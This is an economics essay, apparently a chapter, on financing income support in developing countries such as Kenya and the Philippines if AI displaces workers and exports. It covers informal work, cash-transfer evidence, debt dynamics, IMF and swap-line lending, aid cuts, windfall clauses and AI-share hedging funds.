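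This mismatch is common, because the people AI threatens are not usually the ones cash programmes help. Payroll clerks are highly exposed and roofers hardly at all, according to the World Bank's *AI’s impact on jobs may be smaller in developing countries*. Many people in the poorest third farm or do casual manual work, so few of them would lose a job directly to AI, but they would lose income when laid-off clerks stopped buying their vegetables or hiring them to clean.

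Poorer countries have fewer jobs exposed to automation, but those jobs are not necessarily safer than exposed jobs elsewhere. *Global Automation Atlas* (Garg, Crosta and Baier, 2026) used a language model to judge whether current technology could take over a meaningful part of 18,797 work tasks in each of 124 countries. The share of exposed tasks ranged from 3.3% in South Sudan to 61.6% in China. In every country, tasks where technology could only replace labour outnumbered those where it could only help workers do more, and the gap was wider among exposed tasks in poorer countries. In about half of exposed tasks, technology could do either, depending on how employers organised the work.

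Much of this automation does not need AI. Software that follows fixed rules, such as a payroll program, accounts for more than half of the exposed tasks in low-income countries and about 40% in lower-middle-income ones. A benefit reserved for people displaced by AI would therefore exclude many who lost similar jobs to ordinary software. Paying people who lose a job, whatever the cause, would be simpler and fairer.

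The Atlas measures what firms could do rather than what they have done, and its list of tasks comes from the United States. Judgements by a language model also need outside checks. Garg and colleagues found that their country scores predicted firms' use of technology better than fixed industry scores in 11 of 12 countries. This result supports the differences in exposure more directly than the split between replacing and helping workers.

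### When displaced workers take informal jobs

In a country without unemployment insurance, few people can afford to stay unemployed. A dismissed clerk may drive a motorcycle taxi or sell phone credit instead. Montes-Rojas and colleagues include this choice in their simulation of cheaper imported AI.

Formal firms in the model make tradable goods using machines, formal workers and AI bought from abroad. Informal firms make goods and services for the local market using only labour, and each extra worker adds less output than the one before. About half of all work is informal at the start, and both kinds of firm pay the same wage.

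The result depends mainly on how easily firms can swap workers for AI. The elasticity of substitution measures this as the percentage by which the ratio of AI to workers rises when AI becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour. The paper uses 1.5 for AI that replaces workers and 0.8 for AI that works best alongside them. The table shows the effect of a 1% fall in the price of AI, in thousandths, summed over five years of quarterly changes.

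| | AI replaces workers | AI complements workers |
|---|---|---|
| Formal employment | −0.1 | +0.9 |
| Informal employment | +0.5 to +0.6 | +1.1 to +1.3 |
| Real wage | +4.5 | about +16.6 |

These effects are tiny, and wages rise even where formal jobs disappear. Cheaper AI lets formal firms produce more, and people spend some of the extra income on local services, which raises the price of those services. This demand is strong enough that formal employment falls only if the elasticity is above about 1.35. AI could therefore replace workers in some tasks and still increase formal employment.

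The model's results are less favourable when firms adopt more AI for reasons other than a lower price, for example to copy competitors or reorganise their work around it. Formal employment then drops sharply, and the country's trade balance and foreign debt worsen more than when falling prices drive adoption. This is closer to case A, in which local firms replaced workers and paid the supplier in dollars.

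The model has a single household that supplies all the labour and receives all the profits, so it cannot show who loses. In reality, the clerk would probably earn much less from selling phone credit, and the people already selling it would have a new competitor. Montes-Rojas and colleagues warn that unemployment insurance may miss the people who need it most, because it covers only formal workers.

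The state can find a clerk most easily when she has just lost her job, because the tax office and pension fund have her name, employer and salary on record, and the payroll lists her bank account. Once she works informally, officials can no longer tell whether she is unemployed or how much she earns. A street seller whose income has fallen was never in those records.

One option is to support the clerk without checking whether she has found work. Since 2002, Chile has had individual unemployment accounts that workers and employers pay into, backed by a shared fund for people whose savings run out. Workers can draw on their own savings after leaving a job, even if they start earning informally. But the accounts take years to build up, so they would help little if displacement came soon.

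Informal workers are harder to find, but in 2020 Togo identified them through its voter register, which listed people's occupations, and sent them money by mobile phone. Kenya could also use mobile money, since most adults already have it, but someone would still have to decide who qualifies.

### What happened when poor Kenyans received cash

The best evidence on how cash affects a local economy comes from an experiment in Siaya county in western Kenya, which Dennis Egger, Johannes Haushofer, Edward Miguel and colleagues describe in *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (2022). Between 2014 and 2017, the charity GiveDirectly gave about $1,000 to each of more than 10,500 poor households. The researchers chose half of 653 villages at random, and every household in those villages with a thatched roof qualified.

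The researchers also varied the share of villages that received money in each small area, with two-thirds receiving it in some areas and one-third in others. By comparing these areas, they could measure what happened to neighbours who got nothing. At the peak, a year's payments in the areas that received the most money were worth about 15% of local GDP.

About a year and a half later, households that had received nothing were spending around 13% more than they otherwise would have, roughly the same increase as among recipients. Local businesses and their workers earned more. Prices rose by only about 0.1% on average. Each dollar given raised local income by an estimated $2.50 or so, although the margin of error is wide.

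Prices barely moved because local businesses had spare capacity. A grain mill that had stood idle for half the day could serve more customers without buying another machine. This finding may carry over to a country with mass unemployment, at least for things that local people can make. The experiment also suggests that lost salaries could hurt far more people than those who earned them, because people who lose their salaries spend less at local businesses, whose owners and workers then have less to spend themselves.

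The multiplier of 2.5 does not apply to transfers that Kenya pays for itself. Foreign donors paid for the experiment, so no Kenyan had to spend less. If the government taxed people in Nairobi to pay families in Siaya, shops and workers that depend on those taxpayers would lose income. The country would gain only if the families spent more of the money on local goods than the taxpayers would have.

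The donors also brought in dollars. If each dollar of transfers raised income by $2.50 and a fifth of that went on imports, Kenya would need 50 cents of foreign currency to pay for the extra imports, and the donation supplied a full dollar. A government that created the money at home would still have to find 50 cents of foreign currency for each dollar it transferred, and a national scheme would have to do so for every county at once. The small price rise in Siaya gives little evidence of how a national scheme would affect the exchange rate, because transfers to a few villages are too small to move it.

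### Everyone, or only those in need?

The best argument for targeting is that a poor government can give each poor person more. The 648 billion shillings needed to pay every Kenyan 1,000 shillings a month for a year could instead pay the poorest third 3,000 a month. In *Universal Basic Incomes versus Targeted Transfers* (2018), Rema Hanna and Benjamin Olken used data from Indonesia and Peru to compare the two approaches on the same budget. Targeted payments improved poor people's welfare more, even though officials made many mistakes about who was poor.

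Those mistakes are large. Tesliuc and Martinez Cordova find that the poorest 40% of people make up only 54% of social assistance recipients in the average country, compared with 40% if recipients were chosen at random. Governments often judge poverty by signs such as a family's roof, education and possessions. *A Poor Means Test?* (2018), a study of nine African countries by Caitlin Brown, Martin Ravallion and Dominique van de Walle, found that this method excluded many poor people and that a basic income reduced poverty about as much for the same money.

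The method would be even worse at finding displaced office workers, because a family whose salary stopped last month still has a solid roof, a television and a university degree. If officials waited for these signs to change, help would arrive after the family had sold its belongings.

A universal payment avoids this problem, and its net cost can be much lower than its gross cost. If the government took back 1,000 shillings a month in tax from each person in the richer two-thirds, the net cost would be 216 billion shillings, the same as paying only the poorest third. A worker who lost her job would stop paying the extra tax and keep the payment, without applying for anything. But more than 80% of Kenyan workers outside small farms are informal, and the tax office has no easy way to collect from them.

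In December 2010, Iran raised the prices of fuel and bread, which it had heavily subsidised, and began paying nearly everyone 455,000 rials a month, then worth about $45. The payment stayed the same for more than eleven years, while prices rose more than tenfold. A universal payment can survive politically even as inflation removes most of its value.

Governments could still free up money by ending fuel subsidies. Cattaneo and colleagues put direct subsidies at 1.2% of GDP on average across low- and middle-income countries. Where fuel is imported, ending them would also save foreign currency because people would use less fuel. But low-income countries spend too little on these subsidies to gain much from ending them.

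A government could combine approaches by paying formal workers a short unemployment benefit based on payroll records and expanding its existing cash programme for people without payroll records. For Kenya, the first two schemes together would cost 329 billion shillings, or 1.9% of GDP. That is half the cost of the universal payment, and displaced workers would receive far more. The combination would still miss informal workers who were not poor enough for the cash programme, such as a mechanic whose customers had lost their jobs.

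### For six months, or for good?

Lenders can work out the total cost of temporary support in advance, which is one reason investors tolerated Brazil's large payments in 2020. Governments sometimes end such programmes on time. Okamura and colleagues find that social assistance spending rose by 50% during the pandemic and had largely returned to its earlier level by 2022. If AI displaces people faster than they can find other work, but new work eventually appears, they need temporary support.

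But people use money differently if they know it will last. Abhijit Banerjee, Michael Faye and colleagues tested this in *Universal Basic Income* (2023), another donor-funded experiment in Kenya. Adults in some villages were promised about 75 cents a day for twelve years, a second group got the same amount for two years, and a third got about $500 at the start. After roughly two years, people with the twelve-year promise had started more businesses and earned more from them than those whose payments were about to end, although both groups had received the same amount so far. The lump sum worked about as well as the long promise. People did not work less overall in any of the groups.

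A lump sum could suit a government that cannot afford a permanent payment. In the Kenyan example, each displaced worker would receive 225,000 shillings, about $1,700, on losing their job. The cost would be fixed, and nobody would need to check whether the worker had found informal work. But a worker who bought an imported motorcycle to start a business would use far more foreign currency than one who spent the money gradually on food and rent. They would also have nothing left if the business failed.

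The case for permanent support is that the lost work may not come back. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, consider a future in which AI can do every essential task. Wages then shrink as a share of income, so taxes on wages could not fund a lasting benefit. They favour either paying a basic income that is funded by a tax on capital income and rises and falls with that income, or giving everyone a share of the capital.

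Linking payments to revenue in this way would keep a government from promising more than it can collect, but recipients would get less when revenue fell. In a country that imports its AI, where much of the capital income goes abroad, the payment might stay small even if AI made the rest of the world much richer.

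## Can foreign borrowing, aid or a share in AI profits pay for it?

A country that loses export earnings to AI cannot replace the lost dollars with taxes or newly created money. It can borrow dollars, receive them as aid or earn them on assets it owns abroad. Loans suit a temporary loss, but if the work never comes back, the country needs grants or a lasting income from abroad.

### Who was lending in 2026?

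Investment funds, pension funds, insurers and hedge funds now provide 80% of the foreign money in emerging-market bonds, double their share two decades ago, according to Fendoglu, Khadarina and colleagues in the IMF's Global Financial Stability Report of April 2026. On average, emerging markets owe foreign bondholders about 15% of GDP.

These lenders pull back when investors become nervous. Fendoglu and colleagues measure nervousness with the VIX, an index of how much investors expect American share prices to swing. When the VIX rises by seven points, about as much as it did in early 2022, foreign lending through bonds falls by about 1% of GDP in a quarter. For the Philippines, that would be almost $5 billion. Hedge funds cut their holdings most, while foreign insurers and pension funds hardly react on average. In a crisis, governments that rely on the most nervous investors sell fewer bonds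 abroad and more at home, which for the Philippines would bring in pesos but no dollars.

The war with Iran, which began in late February 2026, tested these lenders. Foreigners withdrew $70.3 billion from emerging markets in March, the most since March 2020, according to Reuters' *Foreign investors pull over $70 billion from emerging markets in March* (2026). But most of the money that left during the year came out of shares, much of it from South Korea and Taiwan, where chip makers' shares had soared in the AI boom. In June, foreigners sold a net $46.1 billion of emerging-market shares and bought $28.3 billion of bonds, according to the Hong Kong newspaper 信報. Governments issued about $170 billion of bonds in the first half of the year, the most for that period in recent years.

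Investors in emerging-market bonds became more cautious after the US Federal Reserve raised interest rates in September for the first time since 2023. They withdrew $7 billion that month, according to Reuters' *Hawkish Fed triggers emerging market outflows in September* (2026), and another $2.1 billion in October, according to EconoTimes' *October Equity Outflows From Emerging Markets Reached $31.7 Billion* (2026). Both sums are small compared with the $246 billion that had flowed into these bonds by the end of September.

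Bolhuis, Roy and colleagues credit better policies and larger local bond markets for the milder outflows of recent years. Poorer countries have gained less from these changes. Low-income countries spend more than 15% of their tax revenue on interest, according to *Rising Sovereign Yields Raise the Fiscal Stakes* (Dabla-Norris and Valdes, 2026).

### What a loan can bridge

Suppose a government owes 60% of GDP, pays 7% interest and has a balanced budget apart from interest. If it borrows to pay for income support, its debt changes each year as follows:

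new debt ratio = old debt ratio × (1 + interest rate) / (1 + growth rate) + support as a share of GDP.

Growth here includes inflation and is measured in the currency of the debt. The table assumes support worth 4% of GDP a year and compares 7% growth with 5% growth, the lower rate being one that might follow a loss of exports.

| Debt, share of GDP | 7% growth, after 10 years | 7% growth, after 20 years | 5% growth, after 10 years | 5% growth, after 20 years |
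|---|---|---|---|---|
| No support | 60% | 60% | 72% | 88% |
| Support for two years | 68% | 68% | 82% | 99% |
| Permanent support | 100% | 140% | 116% | 184% |

If growth recovers, two years of support add eight percentage points to the ratio of debt to GDP, which then stays level. Permanent support adds to the debt every year, and the ratio would level off only if growth exceeded the interest rate. Even with 9% growth, it would not level off until it reached 218%.

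The government also has to find dollars to repay foreign loans. In case B, the country loses $5 billion of export earnings a year. If it borrows that sum every year at 7%, and borrows the interest too, it owes $69 billion after ten years. Interest in the eleventh year is $4.8 billion, so the country needs almost twice as many dollars that year as it did at the start.

Higher interest rates make even temporary support more expensive. Rodrigo Valdes, who heads the IMF's fiscal department, told Xinhua that they force governments to find more money "just to stabilize debt". For the country in the table with debt of 68% of GDP, a rise in its interest rate from 7% to 8% would eventually require an extra 0.6% of GDP a year in taxes or spending cuts.

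### Could AI raise interest rates before it raises incomes?

Ten-year government bond yields in the G7 rose by more than a percentage point between February and September 2026, to their highest level in nearly two decades. Dabla-Norris and Valdes list expected growth from AI as one cause, along with expensive oil, inflation, strong investment and heavy government borrowing.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that AI could push rates up much further. People who expect to be far richer in ten years have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. People who expect AI to kill everyone also have little reason to save. In the simplest version of the theory,

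real interest rate = impatience + yearly risk of death + γ × expected growth in consumption,

where γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. If γ is 1, an extra three percentage points of expected growth raise the real interest rate by three points.

Chow and colleagues find that high real rates on inflation-linked bonds in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada have tended to be followed by faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. This is only a correlation, from four rich countries and overlapping periods. But they find a similar link when they use growth forecasts and the value of new patents, and when they estimate real rates with inflation forecasts from 89 countries.

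A poorer country could therefore face higher interest rates years before AI raised its own income, if it ever did. If a government owed 60% of GDP and its interest rate rose to three percentage points above its growth rate, it would need a surplus of 1.7% of GDP before interest to keep that ratio from rising. That is nearly as much as the unemployment benefit and the cash for the poorest third would cost in Kenya. Barhoumi and colleagues warn highly indebted governments of this effect, but they found little evidence that markets expected extremely fast growth soon.

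Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes a model by Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, in which rates fall instead. Growth rises from 2% to 11%, but the interest rate on safe assets drops to almost zero. The extra return on shares, which compensates investors for risk, rises from 6% to over 20%. Lower safe rates might not help Kenya or Pakistan, because investors consider their bonds risky. Both countries could have to pay more to borrow even as the United States paid less.

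### Reserves and swap lines

Losing half of its outsourcing exports and a tenth of its remittances would cost the Philippines $24 billion a year. The country has its reserves and two main sources of emergency loans.

| | Most the Philippines could borrow | Time to repay |
|---|---|---|
| Regional swap pool, without an IMF programme | $9 billion | Six months, renewable |
| Regional swap pool, with an IMF programme | $23 billion in all | A year, renewable |
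| IMF loans, normal limit | about $17 billion | 3 to 10 years |

The regional pool is the Chiang Mai Initiative, through which Southeast Asian countries, China, Japan and South Korea promise to lend each other dollars. No member has ever drawn on it. Together, the pool and the IMF could lend about $40 billion, enough to cover the loss for 20 months.

Swap lines with a single large country are less dependable. In October 2025, shortly before Argentina's midterm elections, the US Treasury offered the country a $20 billion line, and President Trump suggested that US support depended on the result. Argentina drew about $2.5 billion and repaid it within months. Sri Lanka had a swap line with China worth about $1.5 billion, but could use it only if its reserves covered three months of imports, a condition it no longer met when it needed the money in 2022.

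Building up reserves in advance avoids these conditions, but a government that borrows at 6.5% to hold American bonds paying 4% loses $25 million a year on each billion dollars. Fendoglu and colleagues find that foreign investors pull back less from countries with ample reserves, so reserves may help even if the central bank never spends them.

### Does the IMF protect social spending?

The IMF normally lends a country up to twice its quota in a year and six times its quota in total. A country's quota is its financial contribution to the IMF, which depends largely on the size of its economy. The IMF can lend more, as it has to Argentina. Because the loans must be repaid, IMF programmes usually require governments to raise taxes or cut spending. The loans can give a country time to adjust to a permanent loss of exports, but they cannot replace the exports.

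Many programmes set a minimum for social spending, on areas such as cash benefits, health or education. Most of these minimums are "indicative targets", so missing one does not by itself stop the next payment, whereas limits on the budget deficit are often binding. Sri Lanka, which agreed a $3 billion programme in 2023, met all its numerical targets for the end of 2024 except the one for social spending.

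Studies disagree about how IMF programmes affect social spending. *What Happens to Social Spending in IMF-Supported Programmes?* (2013), by Benedict Clements, Sanjeev Gupta and Masahiro Nozaki, who all worked at the IMF, found that health and education spending rose faster in low-income countries with programmes. Oxfam's *IMF Social Spending Floors* (2023) found that for each dollar the IMF encouraged a group of poor countries to spend on public services, it told them to cut four dollars elsewhere. The 2013 paper did not test social spending floors, and neither study shows that floors would protect cash payments to displaced office workers.

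### The 2021 allocation of special drawing rights

In August 2021 the IMF created special drawing rights (SDRs) worth $650 billion. SDRs are reserve assets that governments can exchange for dollars or other reserve currencies. The IMF distributes them by quota, so the largest shares went to the countries that needed them least. The United States received about $113 billion, while all low-income countries together received about $21 billion.

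A country never has to repay SDRs, but it pays interest on any it has spent, and the rate is unpredictable. It rose from 0.05% in August 2021 to over 4% two years later.

The Philippines received $2.8 billion, enough to cover a loss of $24 billion a year for six weeks. Covering a whole year that way would take a worldwide allocation of $5.6 trillion. Rich countries could pass on more of their share, and have pledged about $100 billion. Most of that goes through IMF funds that lend it out, so the recipients have to repay it.

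### Aid after the cuts of 2025

Grants are the best kind of finance for a permanent loss, because they bring in foreign currency and leave no debt. Grants funded the cash experiment in Siaya. But donors usually decide how much to give year by year.

Rich countries gave about $212 billion of official aid in 2024, including loans and spending on refugees within the donor countries. The United States closed its aid agency, USAID, in July 2025, and Britain decided to cut its aid from 0.5% to 0.3% of national income by 2027. In June 2025 the OECD forecast that aid would fall by 9–17% that year. In October 2026 the IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, still listed declining aid among poorer countries' problems, according to China Daily's *Emerging markets face debt woes* (2026).

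Aid was too small for this purpose even before the cuts. If India and the Philippines each lost half of their outsourcing exports and a tenth of their remittances, together they would need $162 billion a year, about three-quarters of all aid given in 2024. Neither would be a priority, since donors try to favour poorer countries. Aid could do more for a small economy such as Rwanda's, where a few hundred million dollars a year is a large sum.

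### Korinek and Stiglitz's reforms

If AI makes a country richer as a whole, its government can in principle tax the winners and compensate the losers. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021) point out in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* that this fails when the winners live in one country and the losers in another. There is no world government to transfer the money, and few voters would want to send it abroad. Korinek and Stiglitz therefore propose changing the rules that determine who earns the profits in the first place.

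One proposal is to divide a multinational's worldwide profits between countries by a formula. This would make it harder to hide profits in low-tax countries. But Korinek and Stiglitz note that a formula based only on sales may disadvantage poorer countries, which buy less.

They also want developing countries to set up a joint competition authority, because the countries where AI companies are based have a reason to protect the profits those companies earn abroad. Poorer countries would get free or cheaper use of patented technology, and governments would pay for more research that anyone could use. Patent reform might achieve little for AI, though, since companies can keep their algorithms secret. Other rules would stop large companies from monopolising data.

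Cheaper AI would help in case A, where local firms pay $1.5 billion in AI fees. Halving the price would save them $750 million if they used the same amount. Cheaper AI would not help in case B, and could make the loss worse by giving foreign clients another reason to replace outsourced workers. Of these reforms, only the tax formula might raise money from the AI that replaced exports, and only if it counted the places that lost the work.

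Korinek and Stiglitz also suggest that firms that receive government help or build on publicly funded research should give shares to a national fund owned by all citizens. Most leading AI companies are American, so such a fund would mainly benefit Americans. Korinek and Stiglitz would welcome a basic income that covered everyone in the world, but for now they would rather have governments create jobs.

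### Funds paid for by AI companies

In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose that AI companies promise to give away part of any enormous profits they later make. In their example, a company would give away none of its profits below 0.1% of world output, 1% of those between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of those between 1% and 10%, and half of anything above 10%.

World output is now roughly $120 trillion a year. A company that made $500 billion, more than any company has ever earned in a year, would give away $3.8 billion. One that made $2.4 trillion would give away $251 billion, or about $31 for each person in the world. If that money were split equally per person, the Philippines would get $3.5 billion, less than a sixth of the $24 billion loss.

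A company gives up little by promising to share such profits while they seem unlikely, but by the time they arrive it may be powerful enough to break the promise. OpenAI once capped its investors' returns and promised anything above the cap to its non-profit parent. It abolished the cap in 2025, before the cap had ever applied. Competition could also keep profits below the threshold. Customers would then gain through lower prices, but countries that had lost their exports would receive nothing from the fund.

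No leading AI company has adopted the clause. The largest related commitment is the stake of about 26% in OpenAI that the OpenAI Foundation received in October 2025, then worth around $130 billion. The foundation first planned to spend $25 billion on health and on making society more resilient to AI. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Neither commitment entitles a country to compensation for lost exports.

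### Buying AI shares as a hedge

A country could also buy shares in the companies that might replace its workers. If AI destroyed its outsourcing industry, the shares would probably rise and pay for part of the loss. If AI disappointed, the shares might fall, but the workers would still have their jobs.

Suppose a Philippine public fund buys such shares now and plans to pay out 4% of its value each year, the return it hopes to earn after inflation. The table shows how much the fund would have to invest to replace either of two losses, depending on how share prices change by the time the exports disappear.

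| Yearly loss of exports | Share prices halve | Share prices stay the same | Share prices triple |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 billion (a tenth of outsourcing) | $200 billion | $100 billion | $33 billion |
| $20 billion (half of outsourcing) | $1 trillion | $500 billion | $167 billion |

Even if prices tripled, replacing half of outsourcing exports would take an investment worth a third of GDP, which is more than the country's reserves. A fund that only had to last ten years could be smaller, because it could spend its capital too. To replace $4 billion a year, it would need $32 billion if prices stayed the same, or $11 billion if they tripled.

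The hedge works only if the profits go to companies whose shares the fund owns. They might instead go to start-ups the fund could not invest in, or to AI users if open-weight models kept prices low. Chow and colleagues add that faster growth could lower share prices, because it would raise interest rates and so make future profits worth less today.

AI shares could also crash before AI replaced many workers. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) describes 14 deals since 2023 in which AI firms received about $300 billion in shareholders' money and $650 billion in loans in exchange for $1.4 trillion in promises of future revenue. Trouble at one firm could therefore spread to several others. A central bank that had put its reserves into AI shares might have to sell them after a crash, just when foreign lenders were withdrawing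 their money.

Maresca's earlier model, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), supports buying early. In the model, income from AI goes to people according to the wealth they hold when AI arrives, so everyone tries to save more beforehand. Countries with few savings would then fall further behind.

Norway's oil fund, worth around $2 trillion, already owns large stakes in Nvidia and Microsoft. Norway could build the fund because it earned more foreign currency than it needed. Kenya's pension funds had about $19 billion in mid-2025 and are allowed to invest up to 15% of it abroad. If they put that entire $2.9 billion into AI shares and prices tripled, a 4% payout would bring in about $350 million a year. That would pay for the imports that the poorest third of Kenyans would buy with the proposed cash support, but the money would belong to pension savers,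 most of whom have formal jobs. The government would have to tax that money or build a public fund, which would need dollars to buy the shares.
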